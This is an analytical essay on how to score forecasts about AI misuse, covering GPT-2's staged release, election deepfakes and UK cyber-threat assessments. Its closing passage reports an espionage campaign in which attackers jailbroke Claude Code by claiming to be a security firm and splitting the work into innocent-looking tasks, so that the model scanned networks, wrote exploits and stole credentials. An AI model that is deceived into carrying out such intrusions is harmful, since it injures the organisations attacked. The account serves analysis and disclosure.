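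OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and its detection figures suggest how much it could have missed. Its detector caught about 95% of the text that the full model wrote. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that GPT-2 wrote one in every 1,000 social media posts. Out of 100,000 posts, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 4,995 genuine posts, so about 98% of the flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI had said in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The November finding is therefore decent evidence that criminals were not openly trading GPT-2 tools, but weak evidence that no competent spammer was using the model quietly.

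### Two readings of the same text

People disagreed about the warning from the start. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some AI researchers thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. The Decoder later wrote that the feared harms "never materialized". The critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treats GPT-2 as the start of a routine, "Scare, hype, release", that some of the same people repeated at Anthropic in 2026.

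OpenAI later moved closer to the sceptics' view. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump, so it practised by treating weak systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". An earlier wording, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the caution "disproportionate".

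Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as it now says it does with every product, and many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the new account would require anyone who wanted caution to provide overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

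The 2019 post favors Brundage on one part of this dispute. In it, OpenAI justified its decision by citing the falling cost of fake content, the practice of fields such as biotechnology, and the need for time to talk. It did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI, although a company may not state all its motives in a public post.

But the post cannot show whether the alarm was false, because OpenAI had not predicted a specific event that could fail to occur. Similarly, people who call the release a sensible trial cannot show that it was one, because OpenAI called it an experiment but never said what result would count against it.

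The staged release had mixed results as a trial of new publishing habits. By August, the software company Hugging Face and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases, but OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, examines the release as an attempt to change how scientists share their work and largely leaves aside whether the risks were real.

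### Spam and influence operations since

OpenAI learned more about misuse after June 2020, when it began giving developers access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through its own servers. By 2022, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. The company had worried most about political disinformation, especially long misleading articles, so it had limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study suggested that the limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the bigger risk.

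Sceptics thought even the revised worry was too strong. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a blog post written in early 2023 after someone leaked a powerful Meta model, found no documented case of malicious use of such freely available models outside a research study. It argued that the cost of writing lies had never held propagandists back, and that spammers probably struggle more to find gullible readers than to write messages. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, the post also named an observation that should change people's minds. If there were still no reports of malicious use after a few more months, it argued, people should rethink the risk. This criterion is loose, but a prediction of misuse could fail it.

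Reports of misuse did come, though mostly about newer models. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 post and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concludes that everything on the post's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thinks the list left out the most disruptive use of language models, which was producing cheap, low-grade content to make money. He also thinks OpenAI assumed that misusers would be as technically capable as it was, when in practice abuse spread only after simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared.

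It is unclear whether any of this confirms the 2019 warning, because the post is ambiguous about what the warning covered. The post lists misuses of "these models", but the decision concerned only GPT-2. If the warning was about language models in general, it came true, but that doesn't show that holding back GPT-2 was necessary. If it was about GPT-2, it would have justified holding the model back, but there is little sign that it came true. Claiming credit on the general reading while defending the decision on the narrow one would be one of the reinterpretation moves described above. Clark doesn't do this. He says that he and his colleagues have a poor record of judging when such harms will arrive and how large and severe they will be, and he calls that a big problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify policy.

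### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often cite GPT-2 when they accuse people who worry about AI of raising false alarms. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in late 2024, columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' worries, checked several published versions of the accusation and found that none cited a failed prediction. She then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met her standard. The closest was a claim that the protest group StopAI had once warned of extinction from any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. She could not verify it, because the group had reportedly taken the statement off its website. Another reply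 cited The Future Society, a policy organization that in 2023 proposed strict controls on models above the same level, although companies had already released some without disaster. She called the proposal a mistake but not a failed prediction, because calling for a rule is different from predicting a catastrophe without it. She thought it was sensible to postpone GPT-2's release while OpenAI studied the risk.

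Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and many of them were on her side of the debate, so the search is weak evidence by itself. Still, the accusers had a strong reason to produce an example.

Her distinction is sound. A warning is a claim that a harm could happen, and a prediction is a claim about how likely it is to happen by a given time. A recommendation is advice about what to do, which also depends on how bad the harm would be and on the drawbacks of the precaution. People can take a precaution without predicting the harm, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

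However, a recommendation implies a minimum probability. Suppose that delaying a model costs $1 million and the misuse would do $20 million of damage. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of misuse by more than five percentage points. Anyone who recommends the delay is assuming at least that large a reduction, and it is fair to ask them to state it.

Critics reply that a warning which no outcome can refute earns no credit either. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it also applies to the GPT-2 warning. If nobody has made a prediction specific enough to fail, it is no achievement that none has failed. Hastings-Woodhouse partly accepts this. She says that people may reasonably distrust predictions of a disaster that can be postponed forever,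 and that if AI able to disempower humanity has not emerged within ten years at the most, it will be fair to say that her own side cried wolf.

One defense of hard-to-test predictions is that a prediction can be tested only against a rival one. If both sides expect the same events until the end, nothing that happens before then can favor either. This may excuse some forecasters of human extinction, whose opponents often expect the same advances in AI. It is a much weaker excuse for predictions about misuse, because spam campaigns and arrests can be counted every year.

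### When precautions prevent the harm

A forecaster may also say that nothing happened because people listened. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, governments spent billions, and an international center backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the fuss had been unnecessary. A prediction of this kind is self-defeating because the people who believe it act on it and make it false.

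Outsiders had evidence about the year-2000 bug besides how little went wrong on the night. Before the date arrived, engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch an uncorrected program fail. Italy and Russia prepared late and spent far less than the United States, yet had few serious failures. That suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary, although countries with fewer old custom-built systems had less to fix and benefited from corrections that software suppliers had already made. The bug was real, but forecasts of general collapse probably overstated the danger, even for a world that had prepared less.

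Where no such evidence exists, a warner can give two forecasts beforehand, one with the precaution and one without it. For example, a warner might give a 60% chance of serious misuse within a year if a company releases a model openly and 20% if it adds safeguards, while a sceptic says 2% in both cases. If the company adds safeguards and the year passes without serious misuse, an observer who began undecided should lower their confidence in the warner only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98), or about 45%. After an open release and a similarly quiet year, it should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.98), or about 29%. A quiet year with safeguards therefore supports neither side much, and because both forecasts were made in advance, neither side can claim it as a victory.

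GPT-2 allows a better test than most cases because OpenAI withheld the full model at first, then let anyone download it from November 2019. If withholding it had prevented a wave of fake news, the wave should have followed the release, and Clark's account suggests that it did not. A weaker claim is that the delay gave others time to prepare, much as software companies get time to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details. Howard thought this was the best argument for waiting. Supporting this claim would require evidence that people used the time well, and the clearest product of the delay was a detector that OpenAI did not consider accurate enough to rely on alone.

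Clark also sees a drawback to the delay, which he suspects encouraged rivals to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. The company also could not have held the technology back for long. By his rough estimate, a model that cost $100,000 to train in 2019 cost $500 to train five years later.

OpenAI could have published two forecasts in February 2019. The first would have given the chance that outside investigators would document, say, five spam or propaganda campaigns using GPT-2 while OpenAI withheld the full model. The second would have given the chance that they would document five more in the year after the full model's release. Anyone could have scored the first forecast in November 2019, when OpenAI released the full model, and the second a year later. The comparison would have been imperfect, since by then the public had been warned and other groups had built larger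 models, but it would have given both sides a result to argue about.

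## Predictions that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections

GPT-2 could fake only text, but by 2023 cheap tools could also produce deepfakes, which are images, recordings and videos that show people saying or doing things they never did. As many as two billion people were due to vote in 2024, in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico and the United States, and many officials, researchers and executives warned that AI would disrupt the elections. Unlike OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, these warnings had a natural date for checking them, but few of the people who made them explained what "disrupt" meant.

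### The warnings

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he was greatly concerned about language models manipulating and persuading people, with an election coming the next year. That November the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had co-written a position paper on the subject, argued in the University of Southampton's *Can AI be used to undermine elections* (2023) that the public should be "reassured that elections are fully protected". No election result could prove either of them wrong, because neither Altman's worry nor Hall's demand predicted what would happen.

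The World Economic Forum (2024) issued a much-quoted warning in its *Global Risks Report 2024* that misinformation and disinformation would pose "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" over the next two years. The Forum gave a time window and listed countries, but it did not predict an outcome that could be counted. Its ranking of misinformation as the top short-term risk was not a forecast either. According to the think tank IISD, the Forum had asked 1,490 experts to rate how severe each risk was, and a severe risk may still be unlikely.

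CNBC nevertheless reported the ranking as concern about AI "disrupting outcomes". Carolina Klint, an executive at Marsh McLennan, the consultancy that co-produced the report, told CNBC that AI could influence large populations of voters in a new way. In February 2024 the British home secretary, James Cleverly, warned that criminals or people working for hostile states could use deepfakes to hijack the coming general election.

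Researchers at the UK's Alan Turing Institute were more careful. In a study before the British election, they cautioned against fears that AI would directly change results. According to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, they found AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. The 112 included some 2024 elections that had not happened yet, so the share was likely to rise.

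Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse. They recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that they thought AI made lies easier to produce but no easier to spread. They had made the same argument in 2023 about Meta's leaked language model.

Of the six warnings, only Cleverly's named an event that might be observed, a hijacked election, but even he gave no probability and no way to tell whether a deepfake had decided the vote.

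The word "disrupt" can mean that deepfakes circulate, that voters believe them, or that they change who wins. Researchers can measure circulation by counting how often deepfakes are shared, but they have to ask voters what they believed and estimate how people would have voted otherwise. The fact that a deepfake was widely shared does not show that it changed anyone's vote.

### How many deepfakes circulated

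Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. A list by the German Marshall Fund, a research organization, had 133 entries, though it began in September 2023. Both totals are small for a year in which billions of people could vote, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported.

The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found "cheap fakes" (deceptive media made without AI) seven times as often as AI-generated content. In one, somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. These ratios probably understate the AI share somewhat, because a convincing deepfake is harder to recognize than a clumsy edit.

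The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that Turing Institute researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation during the British campaign. They found far more in the United States, including networks of automated accounts posing as American voters, but still called the volume "relatively moderate", according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a review of their work by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

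Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published the lowest figure. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated around major votes in 11 places. Meta was judging its own performance, and the figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and whether they recognized AI content. It is a share of ratings, so it does not show how many people saw each item.

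Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the US election. He thought Meta's policies had been enough to reduce the risk. As with the year-2000 bug, precautions may partly explain why there was so little disruption. But people could try another company's generator after Meta refused them, and some may only have wanted to make a harmless joke.

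*AI-pocalypse Now*, which Carr and Köhler (2024) wrote for the Munich Security Conference, concluded that AI disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". It noted that candidates in Pakistan, Indonesia and India had used AI more heavily, partly to produce their own messages to voters.

### Whether voters were deceived

Kapoor and Narayanan judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to speak to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. That leaves 35 of 74 political cases in which somebody used AI to mislead. They classified the cases by the maker's intent and did not measure how many viewers believed what they saw.

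Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an impersonator could have done the job about as easily, so the uplift from AI was small.

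This is a fair account of one recording played to everyone, but it would not cover a campaign that makes a different message for each voter. At $300 each, 10,000 recordings would cost $3 million, while at $1 each they would cost $10,000. Altman's concern about AI persuading people one at a time was closer to this kind of campaign. The database could hardly test it, because it recorded what people had already done.

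Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that even cheap fakes need people to believe them. They argue that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already think, so extra fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans. The Turing Institute's findings support this view. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee in January 2025 that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. The fakes hardened existing divisions instead of swaying undecided voters.

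During the British campaign, social media users mistook a real candidate for a fake one because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse.

### Whether results changed

Stockwell reported "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. This is good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the elections, since a shift of ten points would have been hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence about close races, where a much smaller shift could change the result.

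If a candidate wins by half a percentage point, a deepfake could have decided the result by getting a quarter of one percent of voters to switch sides. A survey would need about 150,000 respondents to measure support to within a quarter of a point, and it still wouldn't show why anyone switched. Ordinary evidence therefore can't confirm or refute a prediction that deepfakes will decide a close election. The prediction would be testable if it specified a larger effect or an experiment to measure the effect.

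### From changed results to lost trust

After the elections, discussion turned to less direct harm. In his evidence to Parliament, Stockwell discussed the finding about election results, then described "indirect consequences", such as voters no longer being able to tell whether election material was real. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported fears that AI threats, and the hype about them, were eroding trust. Daniel Schiff, who researches political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had helped to "stir partisan animus".

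Forecasters often rescue a prediction by replacing the outcome they predicted with another. Someone who expected deepfakes to change election results can say, if no evidence of this appears, that the real damage was to trust. Similarly, when the inflation James Grant had predicted did not appear in consumer prices, he said it was on Wall Street. The claim about trust may be true, but the forecaster deserves credit for it only if they made it before the vote.

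Some people had already warned of wider harms. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum wrote that false content could end up "disrupting trust in information and institutions". Before the British election, Turing Institute researchers had said that AI had a limited effect on particular results but posed wider risks, including a "degraded and polarised information space", according to TechInformed. Stockwell was therefore repeating his team's earlier position, not changing the subject.

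The Forum's case is less clear because it had also listed deeper social divisions, ideological violence and political repression, and at least one of so many harms was likely to appear somewhere in a year of elections. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2025* (2025) reported that the Forum ranked misinformation as the top short-term risk again in January 2025. A decline in trust would not confirm what Klint and Cleverly said, because they had spoken of influence over voters and a hijacked election.

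None of these predictions was tied to a survey that would show the loss of trust. The polling company Gallup, for example, has asked Americans for decades how much they trust newspapers, television and radio. A forecaster in 2023 could have written, "By 2027, the share who trust the media will be at least five points below where the trend of the previous ten years would put it. Probability: 60%." The trend matters because trust was falling long before deepfakes existed.

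Even a fall of that size would not show what caused it. Trust in elections tends to drop among supporters of the losing side. Warnings about deepfakes could also reduce trust, as *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests. Stockwell made a similar point when he urged Parliament to avoid too much negative speculation. A researcher could separate the two effects by showing some volunteers a deepfake, others a news story about the dangers of deepfakes, and a third group neither, then asking all of them how much they trust real election news. The experiment would measure only short-term effects, but it could show whether deepfakes or warnings reduce trust more.

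### The case for slow effects

People who worry about trust can reasonably answer that the studies of 2024 looked for sudden changes. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, who expects AI images to make voters care less about factual accuracy "in the long term". If trust falls by half a percentage point a year, two surveys of 1,000 people in consecutive years will not detect the change. After ten years, the drop would be five points, just enough to distinguish from sampling error.

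The worry is also plausible because once voters know that any video could be fake, a politician caught on camera can call the recording AI-generated. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt most claims about election deepfakes, consider it a real danger. Stockwell warns of another slow harm, that deepfake pornography could discourage women from standing for office. Several female British politicians were depicted in it in 2024 and said it distressed them.

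These arguments justify a long deadline, but Calvo did not give one. Forecasts of slow harms can include interim checks. Someone who expects a change over ten years could say what should be visible after three. The number of women who stand for Parliament is public, for example, as are many of the occasions when politicians dismiss a recording as fake. Without such checks, a forecaster can always ask for more time.

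### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Predictions for later elections were no more precise. More than 100 national elections were scheduled for 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) examined what had changed about the threat as the tools improved. Its title adds two harms, scams and chatbots fed with false information, that would need to be forecast separately from election results.

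Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, political experts worried that realistic videos "could leave voters confused", according to The Express Tribune (2026). The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), published a month before the vote, noted that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election", but its headline used "could be" and gave no event or number. Dale Leal (2026) made no prediction in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reporting that the effect on voters was "yet to be seen".

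Counting of political ads that used AI did improve. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a list of ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and checked suspicious images. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 33 such ads in May, with about $20 million spent on them, and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent.

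By mid-October the group had found 220 AI-generated ads and $137 million in spending on them, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Only 27% of the ads disclosed their use of AI. The final total after the vote was $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of 2024, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The researchers consider their counts too low because federal law does not require campaigns to disclose AI use. The 2024 figure may be too low for the same reason, but that could explain only a small part of the increase.

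Many of these ads were deepfakes. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). PolitiFact found that AI ads about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June.

People who warned about deepfakes in 2024 have a case that they were right but early about circulation, and the midterms count against anyone who thought the small numbers of 2024 would last. But the midterms don't confirm the warnings as they were made. The World Economic Forum's two-year window closed in January 2026, ten months before the vote. Cleverly had warned of criminals and hostile states, while the midterm examples were mostly paid domestic ads.

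There is still little sign that the AI-generated ads changed results. Talarico won despite being among the candidates most targeted by deepfakes. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads.

These facts don't fully support the headline. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so without the ads Republicans might have lost by more, and Talarico might have won by a larger margin. The ads could also have hurt the side that paid for them. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent saying something they never said.

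A better test would compare neighboring counties on either side of a television market boundary, where similar voters see different ads. A forecaster could have written before the midterms, "There is a 30% chance that in counties where AI attack ads aired, the targeted candidate's vote share will be at least one point lower than in adjacent counties where they did not air." The forecast would still need rules for choosing the counties and accounting for other advertising, and it would miss ads that people saw online. But a gap of less than one point would count against it, however many people had seen a deepfake.

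## Three UK government assessments of AI and cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organizations protect their computer networks, gives a probability for nearly every judgement it publishes, which almost nobody who warned about election deepfakes did. In January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026 it issued assessments of what AI would do for hackers over roughly the next two years. The period covered by the 2024 assessment is over, and the period covered by the 2025 assessment may be about to end, so we can ask how accurate they were. The answer depends less on the probabilities than on how the NCSC described the events.

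### The probability yardstick

The NCSC takes its terms for likelihood from a probability yardstick set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytical standards across the British government. In its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC promised to use the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction".

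| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts the chance at 52% has to round. They also differ slightly from the American ones, in which "likely" runs up to 80%. Both the 2024 and the 2025 assessments print the yardstick once, near the top, and use the words alone after that. The experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that many readers won't keep the numbers in mind, and "unlikely" was the phrase their volunteers misread most. A casual reader takes an "unlikely" attack to be one that won't happen, but on the yardstick it has a chance of between one in four and about one in three.

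A precise probability is of little use if the event is vague or almost bound to happen. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, contain "almost certainly". One is that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade. Another is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give hackers more opportunity to misuse AI. It is hard to imagine what would force the NCSC to withdraw either judgement. A forecaster who gave 95% to a hundred such statements would earn an excellent Brier score, but readers would still not know whether the forecaster understood AI.

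### Did attacks increase?

The leading judgement in the January 2024 assessment was that within two years AI would "almost certainly increase the volume" of cyberattacks and make them more damaging. "Almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, and the deadline was January 2026, so the prediction is more specific than those the World Economic Forum and the British home secretary made about deepfakes. But it doesn't specify how large the increase would be, what baseline to measure it against, or which source would be used to decide whether it had happened.

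The missing baseline matters most, because "increase" could mean two things. It could mean more attacks in 2025 than in 2023, which anyone can check once they know which attacks to count. Or it could mean more attacks than there would have been without AI. Nobody can observe a world without AI, and because the NCSC gave no size for the increase, one extra phishing email would make the judgement true. The NCSC added that defenders' use of AI would "offset" the effect, but didn't say whether its prediction was for the total before or after the offset. It also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it defined only as AI with a transformative impact on society. Stating an assumption beforehand is good practice, but people could disagree about whether this one held.

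Suppose we take the simpler meaning and count attacks. The government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* asks about 2,000 businesses each year whether they noticed a breach or attack in the past twelve months. The NCSC's annual reviews count the incidents its staff helped with, and how many of those they rated "nationally significant". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* gives the figures from the 2025 review. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives the figures from the 2026 review. The survey figures below are by year of publication, and the NCSC's years end in August.

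| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses reporting a breach or attack | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Incidents the NCSC helped with | 430 | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 89 | 204 | 80 |

Someone who chose the bottom row and checked in October 2025 would have called the judgement a great success, because the count had more than doubled to a record high. A year later, they would have found the count lower than at the start. Someone who chose the Breaches Survey would have thought the judgement wrong throughout. The survey samples 2,000 businesses each year, so a fall of seven points is too large to put down to chance. A 95% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the event happens and about 0.90 if it doesn't, so this forecast could rank among the best or worst in the report depending on the row chosen.

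The sources conflict partly because they measure different things. The survey counts the attacks that businesses noticed, which are mostly phishing, and it counts an email that fooled nobody the same as a week-long shutdown. Its 2025 fall came largely from micro and small firms reporting less phishing. The NCSC had expected AI to help low-skilled criminals most with this kind of deception, but it had also predicted that AI would make phishing harder to recognize, and businesses can't report attacks they don't notice. Either a rise or a fall in reported phishing would therefore fit its assessment.

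The count of nationally significant incidents depends on the NCSC's own grading. Its staff handled almost the same number of incidents in the years to August 2024 and August 2025, but the share they rated nationally significant rose from 21% to 48%, then fell to 24% a year later. Attacks may have been much worse in the year to August 2025, or staff may have graded differently or taken on different cases. An outsider can't tell which from the totals. The forecast period also doesn't match the NCSC's reporting years, because the forecast expired in January 2026, five months into a year that the NCSC reports only as a whole.

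The evidence is somewhat better for impact than for volume, though none of the figures below involves AI. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* reports that 18 incidents in the year to August 2025 were "highly significant", the second most serious grade, almost 50% more than the year before. In the Breaches Survey, the share of businesses that suffered a ransomware crime rose from under 0.5% in the 2024 edition to 1% in the 2025 edition, although 1% of the sample is only about 20 firms. Measured by money lost, 2025 was a very bad year. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack that year, and according to Constantin, the NCSC thinks the attack helped hold the country's economic growth to 0.1% in the third quarter.

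ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, a trade article about the 2025 assessment, opens its argument with "Having seen many of the NCSC's predictions come true", although the 2024 forecast still had months to run. The NCSC had made a similar claim even earlier. In its annual review for 2024, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", which restates its January forecast in the present tense. Its press release for the review, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*, makes the same claim and refers to the January assessment in the next sentence. In less than a year, the NCSC had gone from predicting this change to describing it as happening, and it cited the prediction as support.

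### Paragraph 11 and the problem of attribution

In paragraph 11, the last numbered paragraph of the 2024 assessment, the NCSC explained how to tell whether AI had caused an increase in cyberattacks. It wrote that if cyber operations become more numerous, more complex and more damaging, this "will indicate" that hackers have used AI effectively.

This makes the argument circular. The assessment predicts that AI will lead to more attacks, and paragraph 11 uses more attacks as the evidence that AI is contributing. Any increase would therefore confirm the forecast, even one caused by a war, a new ransomware gang or a change in how victims report attacks.

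Analysts can't directly see whether hackers are using AI effectively, so it is reasonable to look for outward signs, and a rise in attacks is some evidence. Suppose that attacks rise in 80% of years when hackers use AI effectively and in 60% of years when they don't. The second figure is high because attacks were mostly rising before chatbots existed. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that hackers are using AI effectively should raise that to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%, after seeing a rise in attacks. "Will indicate" is far too strong for such a small change. After seeing a fall, the observer should lower the estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%.

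A rise in attacks is weak evidence that hackers have harnessed AI. If it were strong evidence, a fall should suggest that they haven't. Nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in the year to August 2026, when hackers had much better models than in 2024. Yet *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, describes AI as "already beginning to reshape" the threat. Better defenses may explain some of the fall, since the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organizations that year to signs that hackers might be inside their systems. But if defenses can cut the count by more than half while AI is spreading, things other than AI can also raise it.

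Attribution is even harder if hackers use AI mainly to improve their existing techniques rather than to invent new ones, as the NCSC expected in both 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, saying in November 2026 that more incidents are coming, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Consistent with this, 88% of incidents at large organizations in the year to August 2026 began with phishing, a flaw in a public-facing application, an abused account or a flaw in a remote service, all methods older than ChatGPT. If Horne is right, an attack that used AI looks to an investigator like one that didn't. A phishing email with perfect grammar may come from a chatbot or from somebody who writes well. The company that runs a chatbot can read what its users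 asked, but a hacker who downloads an open model and runs it on his own machine leaves no such record.

The 2024 assessment contains the beginnings of a better test, a table of how much AI would help three groups of attackers (leading states, middling states and organized criminals, and novices) with five tasks. According to the table, novices would get "significant uplift" in phishing and stealing passwords, but none in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). Organized criminals would get only "minimal uplift" in writing malware. There is no particular reason for a new war or gang to produce this pattern, so if novices began getting into many more networks and then got stuck, that would be evidence of AI's involvement that a national total can't provide. However, the table gives no quantities, and the published incident counts don't separate novices from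 professionals.

One prediction in the 2025 assessment would also have been easy to test. The NCSC wrote that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had "shrunk to days", and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Security companies publish estimates of this time, but the NCSC didn't choose one to test its prediction against.

### "Unlikely to 2027"

The 2025 assessment also contains the most specific prediction of the three. The NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", and added that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". Hackers could not yet carry out such attacks, and "unlikely" meant a probability of 25–35%. Within fifteen months, three events had led people to argue about whether such attacks had been developed.

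In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report describes how hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September and believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in. A small number of the intrusions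 succeeded. Claude also invented passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

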